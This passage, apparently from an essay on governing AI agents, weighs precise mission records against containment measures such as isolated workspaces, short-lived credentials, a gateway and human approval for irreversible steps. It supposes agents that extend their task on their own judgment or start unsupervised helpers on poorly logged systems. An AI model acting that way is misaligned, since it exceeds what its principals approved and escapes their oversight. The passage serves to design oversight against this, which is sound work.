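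Passing the original limits to every system in the chain is sensible, but it reveals something about the user's purpose to each of them. The payment service must also interpret the limits as the company that wrote them did, and a signature can't ensure that two companies mean the same thing by "supplier".

### Whether a well-kept mission record is enough

Even a company that keeps its records current can lose control of an agent. After approval, the agent keeps reading material that nobody had seen, and it may decide that another step is obviously necessary. It may also create unplanned helpers, perhaps on systems with poorer logs. A narrow record leads to frequent requests for extensions, which tempt people to widen it. On this view, the company also needs containment: isolated workspaces, short-lived credentials, a gateway that no tool can bypass, and human approval for irreversible steps.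 These measures limit the damage even when the record is wrong.

This argument is convincing for a job like the supplier-cost question, where the record has to leave the agent a lot of discretion. It is less convincing for the June job, where the record lists the tools, dates and amounts, so the agent can't quietly extend its task through the gateway. The remaining dangers are a tool that the gateway doesn't cover and a helper that never receives the record.

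Containment can't replace the record either. An isolated workspace and a short-lived credential wouldn't stop a draft for a May invoice, because only the record excludes May. Both approaches depend on the same gateway, so a company can use both and mainly has to decide where to spend its effort. That effort is best spent on exact fields for June and on containment for supplier costs.

A helper that an agent starts at two in the morning remains a problem for both, because nobody is there to approve its task. The company can list in advance, in the mission record, which kinds of helper the agent may start and with what limits. Any other helper should wait until somebody arrives at work.
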